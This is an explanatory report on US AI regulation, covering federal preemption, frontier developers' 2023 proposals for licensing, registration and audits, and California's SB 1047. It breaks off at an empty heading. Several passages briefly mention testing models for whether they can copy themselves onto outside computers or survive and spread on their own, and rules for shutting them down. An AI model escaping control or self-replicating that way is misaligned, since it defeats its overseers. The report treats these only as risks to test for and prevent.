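# Frontier AI developers' shift from welcoming regulation to seeking federal preemption

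## Federal preemption and the 2023 turn in AI policy

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. In 2023 the best known of them told governments that AI needed regulation, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for it. By 2025 most of them wanted the federal government to stop the states from regulating AI, and people with ties to the companies were funding election campaigns to that end. In 2026 OpenAI returned to Congress to ask for mandatory rules.

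In 2025 the companies wanted federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The term covers measures that would affect the same state law in very different ways, so a company can support one kind of preemption and oppose another without contradicting itself.

### How a federal law displaces a state law

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and state judges must follow it over their own state's statutes. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, describes two kinds of preemption. In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. In implied preemption, a court infers from a federal law's structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace state law without saying so explicitly. The court may find that federal rules fill a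 whole field, as they do in nuclear safety, or that state and federal law conflict, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's aims.

Conflict preemption applies when a state law conflicts with federal law, and there is very little federal law on AI. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) therefore doubts that many state AI laws will be vulnerable to it until the federal government adopts significant AI rules. Bullock also points out that companies could have brought such cases themselves, and that apparently none had done so against the most prominent state laws by December 2025. xAI later sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state rewrote the act before any court ruled.

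When Congress writes a preemption clause, its effect depends heavily on the wording. Courts traditionally presume that federal law leaves the states' ordinary powers alone unless Congress clearly intended otherwise. But the Supreme Court has applied this presumption unevenly, Adkins and colleagues note, and in 2016 suggested that it does not apply to express preemption clauses at all. Federal law can also preempt more than its clause covers. In *Geier v. American Honda*, the Court held that federal car-safety rules blocked a type of state-law injury claim that the statute's preemption clause did not reach.

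The Constitution gives the president no power to preempt state AI rules by executive order, and Congress has not delegated that power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025). The order that President Trump signed against state AI laws in December 2025 therefore preempts none of them, though it directs federal officials to sue states, withhold grants and draft a bill for Congress.

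Sehgal (2026) told Vermont legislators in *AI Executive Order Presentation* that a federal regulation can preempt state law but an executive order cannot. An agency has only the powers Congress gave it, however, and that limit is now in dispute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comment on a policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) reports the exchange and notes that none of the main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year had been a statute.

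### Floor, ceiling, moratorium and money

A state might require every frontier developer to publish a safety plan explaining how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds any. The state might also require each developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. The federal government could respond in four ways, all called preemption.

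Congress could set a floor. It might require developers to publish a plan, without mentioning auditors, and leave states free to ask for more. A state law that also required an auditor would then remain fully in force. Federal law would override only weaker state laws, such as one that let companies file their plans in secret. Under the federal statute on electronic money transfers, for example, a state law that gives consumers greater protection does not count as inconsistent with the federal one. Someone has to decide which law protects more, and Congress has sometimes specified who. Adkins and colleagues note that it chose the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for laws on settling home purchases. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for "floor preemption" in an AI bill in November 2026, and Broadband Breakfast lists who would decide such cases as an open question.

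With a ceiling, Congress might require the same plan but forbid states to add to it. The audit rule would then be preempted, even if a developer could easily comply with both laws. The Supreme Court struck down California's rules for slaughterhouses because the federal meat statute barred state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own, even though slaughterhouses could obey both. The state's rule on publishing plans might survive, because the Court has read two statutes with similar wording to allow state duties that match the federal ones, and to let states give injured people a right to damages when those duties are broken.

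How much preemption harms the public depends on how strict the federal rules are. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Trahan wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. That version would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas of catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also have required the larger developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to yearly audits, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Under such a bill, a state with its own audit rule would lose it, but its residents would get a federal one. The state would also permanently lose the power to go further if the federal rule proved too weak.

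The advocacy group ARI objected that the FRONTIER Act would displace state laws immediately, while the private audit market the act relies on would take years to set up. Until that market exists, the act's ceiling on state regulation would work much like a moratorium for that part of the law.

A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period. The one the Senate struck from a budget bill in July 2025 had no federal rules to replace the state laws. Under that kind of moratorium, a state law requiring developers to publish safety plans would stay on the books, but officials couldn't enforce it until the period ended, and publishing a plan would be voluntary until then. Congress can also combine a time limit with federal rules, as in the House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That draft would create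 a federal framework and bar state laws on AI development for three years, but leave in place state laws on how people use and deploy AI.

Under the last method, the federal government withholds a grant from the state but leaves its law fully in force. The developer must still publish its plan and pay its auditor, and state legislators have to decide whether the law is worth losing the grant. Although this is not strictly preemption, Bullock considers it the part of the December 2025 order most likely to affect state legislation, because it puts at risk a share of broadband funding that may exceed $21 billion. The pressure would be greater on poorer rural states, which need the money, than on California and New York, which can afford to refuse it.

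So far the evidence that the threat works is mixed. Brennen (2026) reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that 29 states had enacted AI laws that year by 1 July, down from 39 by the same date in 2025. The number of laws fell proportionally much less, from 121 to 109. If broadband money explained the drop, the states that held back should have the most to lose. They did have more at stake on average, about $921 million each against $742 million for the other states, but Brennen calculates that a single new law in California would give the other states the higher average.

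Political language tends to blur these differences. A critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Supporters of preemption often speak of a "federal framework". Bullock calls this a euphemism and thinks it has caught on because voters like the idea of federal AI rules much better than that of stopping the states. When a company asks for "one national standard", readers can tell which of these measures it has in mind only by checking what federal duties come with it and what the states may still do.

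### Why the states became the main regulators

Congress has passed narrow laws on AI, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which targets intimate images published without consent, but no general AI law. Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) reported in September 2026 that members had introduced dozens of AI bills. Later that month, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that only a fairly toothless measure on electricity costs had a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and its sponsors were still rewriting it in late November.

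State legislatures moved much faster. They considered fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. They introduced 634 and enacted 99 in 2024, then introduced 1,208 and enacted 144 in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,500 bills for 2026. Other trackers also show growth, but their totals differ somewhat because they define an AI law differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which counts only laws that contain the words "artificial intelligence", finds 150 for 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020.

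Engine, which speaks for startups, argues that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. That is true in some markets, but the headline totals exaggerate the burden on developers. Of the 144 laws that MultiState counted for 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 bound only public bodies and 27 imposed no duties on anyone. Only 28 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or deploy AI, and most of those covered a single profession or use. The number of bills aimed at the private sector rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), but most bills never become law.

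Laws on the safety of frontier models are rarer still. California and New York enacted theirs in 2025, and Illinois legislators passed a third in 2026 that adds yearly outside audits. Chatbot rules also apply to the same companies and have spread further. In the first half of 2026, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots and similar products, eight of them in states under full Republican control.

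### The developers

The six companies differ in their businesses and in what they do with their models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot take them back. A rule that holds developers responsible for what others do with their models is therefore a greater burden on a company that gives its weights away.

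OpenAI sells ChatGPT and access to the models behind it. It keeps the weights of its leading models private, though it released two smaller open-weight models in 2025. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, largely to businesses and programmers, and has not released their weights. Google uses its Gemini models in its search engine and office software and sells access to them through its cloud service. It keeps Gemini's weights private but publishes those of a smaller family, Gemma. Meta makes most of its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. In 2023 it began letting outsiders download the weights of its Llama models, which made it the most prominent American company supporting open release. Microsoft sells software, cloud computing and the Copilot assistants, and is a major investor in OpenAI, whose models it resells. It has published the weights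 of its small Phi models. Elon Musk's xAI sells the chatbot Grok and has released the weights of some older versions.

### The 2023 turn

In autumn 2023, governments began making policy on catastrophic risk from AI, meaning mass casualties or comparable harm through misuse or loss of control. On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors later chose the same threshold. The order also covered watermarks, privacy, civil rights and jobs. Two days after the signing, Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Around the time of the summit, Britain and the United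 States announced the first AI safety institutes, public bodies with the technical staff to test such models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

All six companies sent people to Bletchley, and some had spent the preceding months asking for rules. Bullock reports that in the leaked draft of Trump's December 2025 order, the White House attributed California's and Colorado's AI laws to a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. The phrase does not appear in the signed order, but the same suspicion applies to the requests for rules in 2023.

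Congressional hearing records offer a rough first check on how far industry brought about the 2023 turn, but they do not settle the question. By Stanford HAI's count, the number of witnesses at hearings on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023. Industry supplied 27% of witnesses in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, almost the same share as in the previous Congress. Its share rose to 37% only in the next Congress, when federal policy had already swung towards deregulation. These figures cover hearings on every kind of AI question, and they do not measure private meetings, advice on drafts or the effect of a famous executive's warnings.

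## What developers asked governments for in 2023

People who say the AI industry welcomed regulation usually cite Sam Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023. In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government might require licences and tests for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Under a licensing rule, a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases certain models. Airlines, banks and drug makers work under such rules, but software companies mostly do not.

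Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, then asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reports that Altman first proposed a federal AI regulator. It would license projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. According to a Hygo News transcript, he also proposed safety standards and independent audits. Before release, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether it can copy itself onto outside computers. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would check the results.

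All of this would have bound developers by law. But Altman did not say where the threshold should be, and he told the senators that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools vastly outweighed their risks. GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, might well have fallen below the threshold. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 to ask for regulation that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023.

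AI companies already disagreed about regulation at the 2023 hearing. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified alongside Altman, urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under IBM's plan, nobody would need permission to train a model, however powerful. A company using AI for a high-risk purpose would have to assess its effects, including any bias, and consumers would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine.

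### The proposal for an international authority

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, went further in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that within ten years AI systems could exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They thought projects to build such systems would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. Above some threshold of capability or computing power, the new agency could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

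They also raised the possibility of slowing AI development. The leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year, with the new authority backing the agreement, or major governments might set up a joint project that includes existing efforts. As a first step, companies could voluntarily adopt some of the requirements the authority might one day impose, and individual countries could then put them into law.

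The proposal would not have affected most of the industry. The founders wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to remain free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", and they compared the risks of current systems to those of other internet technologies. They gave no figure for the threshold and no date for creating the authority. The request was far-reaching but remote, since neither the systems to be regulated nor the institution that would regulate them existed.

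### How a licence would have worked

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), published on 25 May, endorsed Altman's call for licensing, supplied much of the detail it lacked, and backed a new regulator to run the licensing. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) set out that company's own version in June. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, had asked in April how government could hold AI developers to account. It received roughly 1,447 comments, by its own count (NTIA, 2023).

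Anderljung and colleagues published the most systematic account, *Frontier AI Regulation*, in July. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft wrote it with academics and think-tank researchers, though it included a note that co-authorship did not commit their employers. The paper gave three reasons for treating the most capable models differently from other software. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Once a model is in use, its developer may be unable to stop people from misusing it. Models also spread, through theft, copying or open release, to people regulators cannot reach.

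Microsoft wanted developers to notify the government before large training runs, and OpenAI suggested that developers might have to register them. To determine which runs counted, Microsoft proposed starting with the amount of computing power used in training. This is easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model can do, and it becomes a worse one as better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Microsoft wanted to replace it soon with a measure based on dangerous abilities. OpenAI instead suggested licensing models likely to prove more capable than those "previously shown to be safe", a threshold that would rise each time a stronger model was shown to be safe.

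The developer would then apply for its licence. Anderljung and colleagues considered licences both for training a model and for releasing it. A regulator that acts only at release can examine the finished model, but a thief may already have copied it. Before training, the regulator has no model to examine and can check little more than the developer's security and its plans for testing.

Microsoft envisaged that the developer would then test the model through risk assessments that look for dangerous or "breakthrough" capabilities and extensive trials by experts inside and outside the company, with several checkpoints along the way. The results would determine how widely the developer could release the model and under what restrictions. After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model and report important findings to the regulator, which could withdraw the licence if the model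 proved unsafe. Withdrawal would work for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but would achieve little if the public had already downloaded the model's weights.

Microsoft also wanted to license the data centres, since a developer might ignore the regulator. Training a leading model takes equipment that is hard to hide. The machine Microsoft had built for OpenAI in Iowa contained more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors. To get a licence, a data centre's operator would have to meet cyber and physical security standards. It might also have to check who its customers were, much as banks do to prevent money laundering, and report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. OpenAI likewise called licences for computing providers a "powerful complementary tool for enforcement".

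Microsoft also proposed that AI systems controlling power grids, water supplies or city traffic should have "safety brakes", meaning a reliable way for people to shut them off, and should run in licensed data centres. Microsoft thought existing law was sufficient for most other uses. For example, the ban on discrimination in mortgage lending still applies when a bank uses AI.

The licensing advocates differed in how firmly they committed to it. Microsoft promised to help governments define the threshold, write the requirements and enforce them. OpenAI's June comment mostly describes the company's existing practices, such as publishing reports on new models. Licensing appears at the end, in a short passage that repeatedly uses the word "could" and applies to "future generations" of models. Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing as the strictest of several options, after voluntary certification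 and a regulator with powers to penalise violations. They thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023 and would be justified only if models began to threaten public safety on a large scale.

### Anthropic's registry and mandatory tests

Anthropic asked for similar oversight but not for a licence. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), also written for the NTIA, proposed that developers register large training runs with their home government, in a confidential registry, before starting them. A developer might have to disclose the model's size and type, computing power, expected completion date, safety plan, and procedures for monitoring and halting the run. Anthropic suggested 10²⁶ computing operations as a plausible starting point for the registration threshold, the same figure that President Biden's executive order adopted that October.

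It also asked the government to make outside red teaming a condition of release. In red teaming, experts try to make a model behave harmfully. Companies would have to disclose how they had evaluated their models and what they had found, though not necessarily to the public. If a model exceeded a set level of risk and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators. In practice this would come close to licensing releases, except that a developer could go ahead by default instead of waiting for permission.

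Anthropic said openly that almost all expertise in red teaming was inside the AI companies, so it wanted governments to build up outside testers before making their approval compulsory. Since November 2022 it had been working with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test whether its models could survive and spread on their own. The auditors still depended heavily on Anthropic's staff, which the company acknowledged was a conflict of interest. Independent audits therefore barely existed, which would have made a law requiring them immediately difficult to carry out. Altman's proposal faced the same difficulty, although he had presented audits as something an agency could simply demand.

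Anthropic warned that rules based mainly on computing power would catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones, but it proposed a computing threshold for use until better tests existed. It also opposed making developers solely liable for all harm from their models, arguing that the businesses that build on a model and the people who use it should share responsibility. But it was open to carefully designed liability for companies that failed to look for risks or disclose them.

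Anthropic introduced the submission in a post, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, and wrote that the recommendations captured some of its core policy proposals. In July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified that powerful new models should have to pass safety tests before release. He was speaking to the Senate subcommittee that had earlier heard from Altman.

### Google's case for existing agencies

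Google, by contrast, saw no need for a new regulator. It told the NTIA that it preferred a "hub-and-spoke approach" to a "Department of AI", as Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) reports. The hub, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a federal agency that develops technical standards. It would advise the regulators that already oversee banking, health care and other industries, and those regulators would apply the rules. Google argued that AI raises different problems in a hospital and in a bank, and that a health regulator knows hospitals better than a new AI agency would.

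Some independent researchers also preferred this model. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist and prominent critic of the AI companies, agreed that systems should be certified before use, but thought the process should depend on the system's purpose.

However, the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* pointed out that NIST cannot enforce its standards and would need new powers from Congress to do so. Google's plan would bind companies only where some other regulator already had authority. A bank using a chatbot to assess loans, for example, would answer to bank regulators. Licensing was meant to cover developers that might otherwise have no regulator, such as one that had trained a model capable of helping someone make a weapon but had not yet sold it.

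Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told the Washington Post that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator to license large language models, but wanted government to look at the technology "more holistically". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability* reports that Google accepted some government intervention for high-risk uses, in proportion to the risk. However, the company wanted to work with regulators it already knew and to keep the general-purpose model largely outside their oversight.

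Meta and xAI were less involved in the licensing debate. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, which a licensing agency could not have reversed. Elon Musk announced xAI the same month. In March he had signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asking governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not agree.

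### The absence of state law

In their main proposals, the developers did not ask Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Altman's opening statement, OpenAI's two documents, Microsoft's licensing plan and Anthropic's recommendations do not mention state AI laws. Google described the structure it wanted "at the national level". Anthropic warned of a "patchwork", a word that companies later often used about the states, but it meant conflicting certification rules in different countries. Its example was an early version of the EU's AI Act that would have required developers to train products for the European market on European data alone.

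The companies that asked for a federal regulator in 2023 did not say whether states could add requirements to its licences. Their silence is not evidence that they supported state regulation. No state had a safety law for frontier models that year, so there was little to preempt. A federal licensing law might also have displaced state rules without anyone asking for it, as federal law does in nuclear safety, the field to which OpenAI's founders compared their own.

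A company could ask for a federal licence in 2023 and for federal preemption in 2025 without contradicting anything it had said about the states. But if it asked for preemption without a licence or some comparable federal duty, it could not easily claim that its position was unchanged.

### OpenAI and the European AI Act

While Altman was asking Washington for new rules, the European Union was completing a law that would apply to OpenAI's products. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. It placed the heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, who would have to manage risks, document how the systems worked and ensure human oversight. Legislators were debating whether general-purpose models, which can be used for almost anything, should also count as high-risk.

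On 24 May 2023, eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. He was concerned that the draft might classify systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. After European officials objected, he wrote on 26 May that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

On 20 June, TIME reported that OpenAI had already lobbied privately to weaken parts of the Act. Its report drew on documents TIME had obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. In a paper sent to European officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave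 makers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosures about copyrighted training material.

OpenAI replied that it had sent the paper at the request of European policymakers, to explain how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, and that the Act had since changed substantially. It said it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A spokesperson also told TIME that the company had supported the separate category for foundation models.

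The documents show that OpenAI asked for changes and that the text moved toward its position, but not that OpenAI caused the movement, because Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on businesses that apply a model to a high-risk use rather than on the company that makes the model. OpenAI wrote its paper before it released ChatGPT, and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

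In both Washington and Brussels, OpenAI wanted governments to spare the systems it was already selling, a consistency that the charge of hypocrisy tends to miss. In Washington it proposed strict rules for future models, which would have little effect on its business in the near term. In Brussels, where legislators had a binding text in front of them, it asked for less regulation. Critics saw self-interest in OpenAI's focus on regulating later models, but that focus also fits a sincere belief that the serious danger lay ahead.

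### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

The companies' first joint commitments to the US government were voluntary. OpenAI had told the NTIA in June that it saw a role for voluntary commitments "even before new laws are fully implemented". Microsoft had already offered some in its May blueprint, including an annual report on its AI safety work and testing of high-risk systems by experts independent of the product team.

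On 21 July the White House announced commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect unreleased model weights from theft, make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, and report publicly what their models could and could not do. They also promised to develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, to study AI's risks to society, and to apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change.

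On paper, this covered much of what Altman and Anthropic had wanted the law to require. But no agency was responsible for checking whether companies kept their commitments, and the document set no penalties and few deadlines. A company could choose its own outside testers, decide how much testing was enough, and release a model that had done badly in those tests. It did not have to register a training run or wait for approval. If a company publicly broke a promise, the Federal Trade Commission might have been able to treat the promise as a deceptive business practice. The commission would have been punishing the company for misleading the public, though, so a company could avoid this by openly withdrawing its promise.

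The commitments were also narrow in scope. Where they concerned particular models, they applied only to those more powerful overall than the industry's current best, which left out GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force, but Congress passed no such rules. In October, Biden's executive order made one part compulsory by requiring reports on safety test results, but it created no licence and gave no official the power to block a release.

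### Who asked for what

Developers asked for measures ranging from an international inspectorate to advice for existing regulators. Only some of these measures would have required a company to get government approval for its next model.

| Company and occasion | What it asked for or offered | Would it bind? | Models covered | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Senate testimony, May 2023 (Hendrix; Fox News) | A licensing agency, safety tests and independent audits | Yes | Those above an unspecified level of capability | Not mentioned in the opening statement |
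| OpenAI, on superintelligence, May 2023 | An international authority with powers of inspection | Yes, eventually | Future systems far beyond those of 2023 | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft, May 2023 | A new agency to license models and data centres; safety brakes for critical infrastructure | Yes | "Highly capable" models, at first defined by computing power | Not mentioned in the licensing plan |
| Anthropic, to the NTIA, June 2023 | Registration of large training runs; outside testing before release | Yes, without a licence | Runs of about 10²⁶ operations or more for registration; advanced models for testing | Not mentioned in the recommendations |
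| OpenAI, to the NTIA, June 2023 | Development of registration and licensing rules | Yes, once adopted | Future generations of the most capable models | Not mentioned |
| Google, to the NTIA, June 2023 (Newsio) | Existing regulators, with advice from NIST | Only where a regulator already has authority | Mainly AI in particular industries | Proposal addressed the national level |
| OpenAI, to EU officials, September 2022 | No automatic high-risk status for general-purpose models | It would have reduced binding duties | GPT-3 and similar models | Does not apply |
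| Seven companies, including Meta, to the White House, July 2023 | Testing, security and disclosure | No | Mostly models beyond the best of mid-2023 | Not mentioned |

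## California's SB 1047 and the first binding proposal, 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. The bill was fully drafted, while most of what the companies had asked of Washington in 2023 existed only in outline. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May, the Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

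### What SB 1047 would have required

As sent to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. A company could also become responsible for a covered model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on new data, but only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the numbers of operations, but it could have adjusted the dollar amounts only for inflation. A startup building an app on someone else's model would have fallen far below the thresholds for both training and fine-tuning.

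The bill addressed "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model acting with little human supervision also counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill covered other harms of comparable severity too, but excluded any harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

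Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would also have had to publish a version without trade secrets or sensitive security details, and the state attorney general could have requested the full text.

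The developer also had to be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

The bill would have required the developer, before releasing a model, to test it, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

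The bill barred developers from silencing or punishing employees and contractors who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner about a violation or a dangerous model. These protections applied even if the company had broken no law. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* reports that an Assembly committee expanded them in June, shortly after more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had called for them in an open letter. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were still legal.

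The attorney general could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that barely met the threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how closely it had followed that protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers.

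### The August amendments and Anthropic's change of position

The bill had been stricter earlier in the summer. It would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state body to issue safety guidance and set up accreditation for auditors. A developer that lied to the state about its tests could have faced prosecution for perjury. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter, circulated by the incubator Y Combinator, warning that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener disputed this because the perjury clause punished lying, not failure to foresee misuse.

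On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. Anthropic wanted the bill to rely mainly on deterrence instead of enforcement before harm occurred. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not decide what went into it. Officials could act before harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or carry out its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

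Anthropic compared AI with laptops to explain why developers should be held responsible for crimes other people commit with their models. A court would not blame a laptop maker for an attack that a terrorist planned on one of its laptops, because the company cannot stop someone from using a laptop that way. AI developers can train their models to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that they have a duty to investigate such uses and take reasonable steps against them.

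This was less advance oversight than the registry and compulsory outside tests that Anthropic had proposed in 2023. The company based the change on its experience with its own safety policy, which was less than a year old and had revealed many ambiguities when first applied to a product launch. It reasoned that a state agency that had never built such models might therefore write bad practices into law. The change is less abrupt than it looks, because Anthropic had already warned in 2023 that outside testers needed time to develop their skills.

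In August legislators replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties, dropped the planned division and moved some of its functions to an existing state agency. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve the agency's rules on thresholds. Pluribus News reports that the amendments also limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or a threat to public safety. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts already use in negligence cases, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe.

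Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and the final bill also adopted the company's proposal to make the quality of a protocol relevant to liability. Legislators rejected other requests, keeping the broad whistleblower rules and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. They also still let the attorney general seek a court order before any harm had occurred.

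On 21 August Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the company's version. Anthropic (2024) believed, but was not certain, that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", and it did not formally endorse the bill in the letter. Amodei still worried that auditors would have to judge something as vague as reasonable care, and he asked the governor to avoid overreach if he signed. That October, Anthropic argued more generally for rules of this kind in *The case for targeted regulation*.

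### How SB 1047 compared with the 2023 proposals

Much of SB 1047 resembled the companies' 2023 proposals. The largest difference was that the bill did not require a licence.

| Measure | What companies proposed in 2023 | What SB 1047 contained |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | OpenAI and Microsoft: licences for the most capable models | No licence |
| Models covered | OpenAI: an unspecified level of capability; Microsoft: computing power at first; Anthropic: about 10²⁶ operations for registration | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million |
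| Notice before training | Microsoft: notice to the government; Anthropic: a confidential registry | A published protocol, with a copy to the attorney general |
| Tests before release | OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic: tests involving outside experts | Compulsory tests, which the developer could run alone |
| Audits | OpenAI: independent audits | Yearly outside audits from 2026 |
| Shutdown | Microsoft: "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure | Shutdown of training and of all copies under the developer's control |
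| Data centres | Microsoft: licences and customer checks | Customer checks only |
| Liability | Anthropic: open to carefully designed liability for failing to look for risks | Damages and penalties |
| Whistleblowers | Not among the companies' main requests | Protection for employees and contractors |

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that companies would not need a government agency's permission to train a model. Bengio and Hinton are among the most cited researchers in AI. As they said, SB 1047 required no licence, so a developer could have released a model on its own judgement, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court to stop it.

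The bill was therefore milder for established developers than what OpenAI and Microsoft had proposed a year earlier, but in some respects it was more demanding. It would have applied to the next generation of models rather than to a distant superintelligence, added liability to the duties to test and report, and given employees a way to take their concerns to the state.

### OpenAI's case for federal rules

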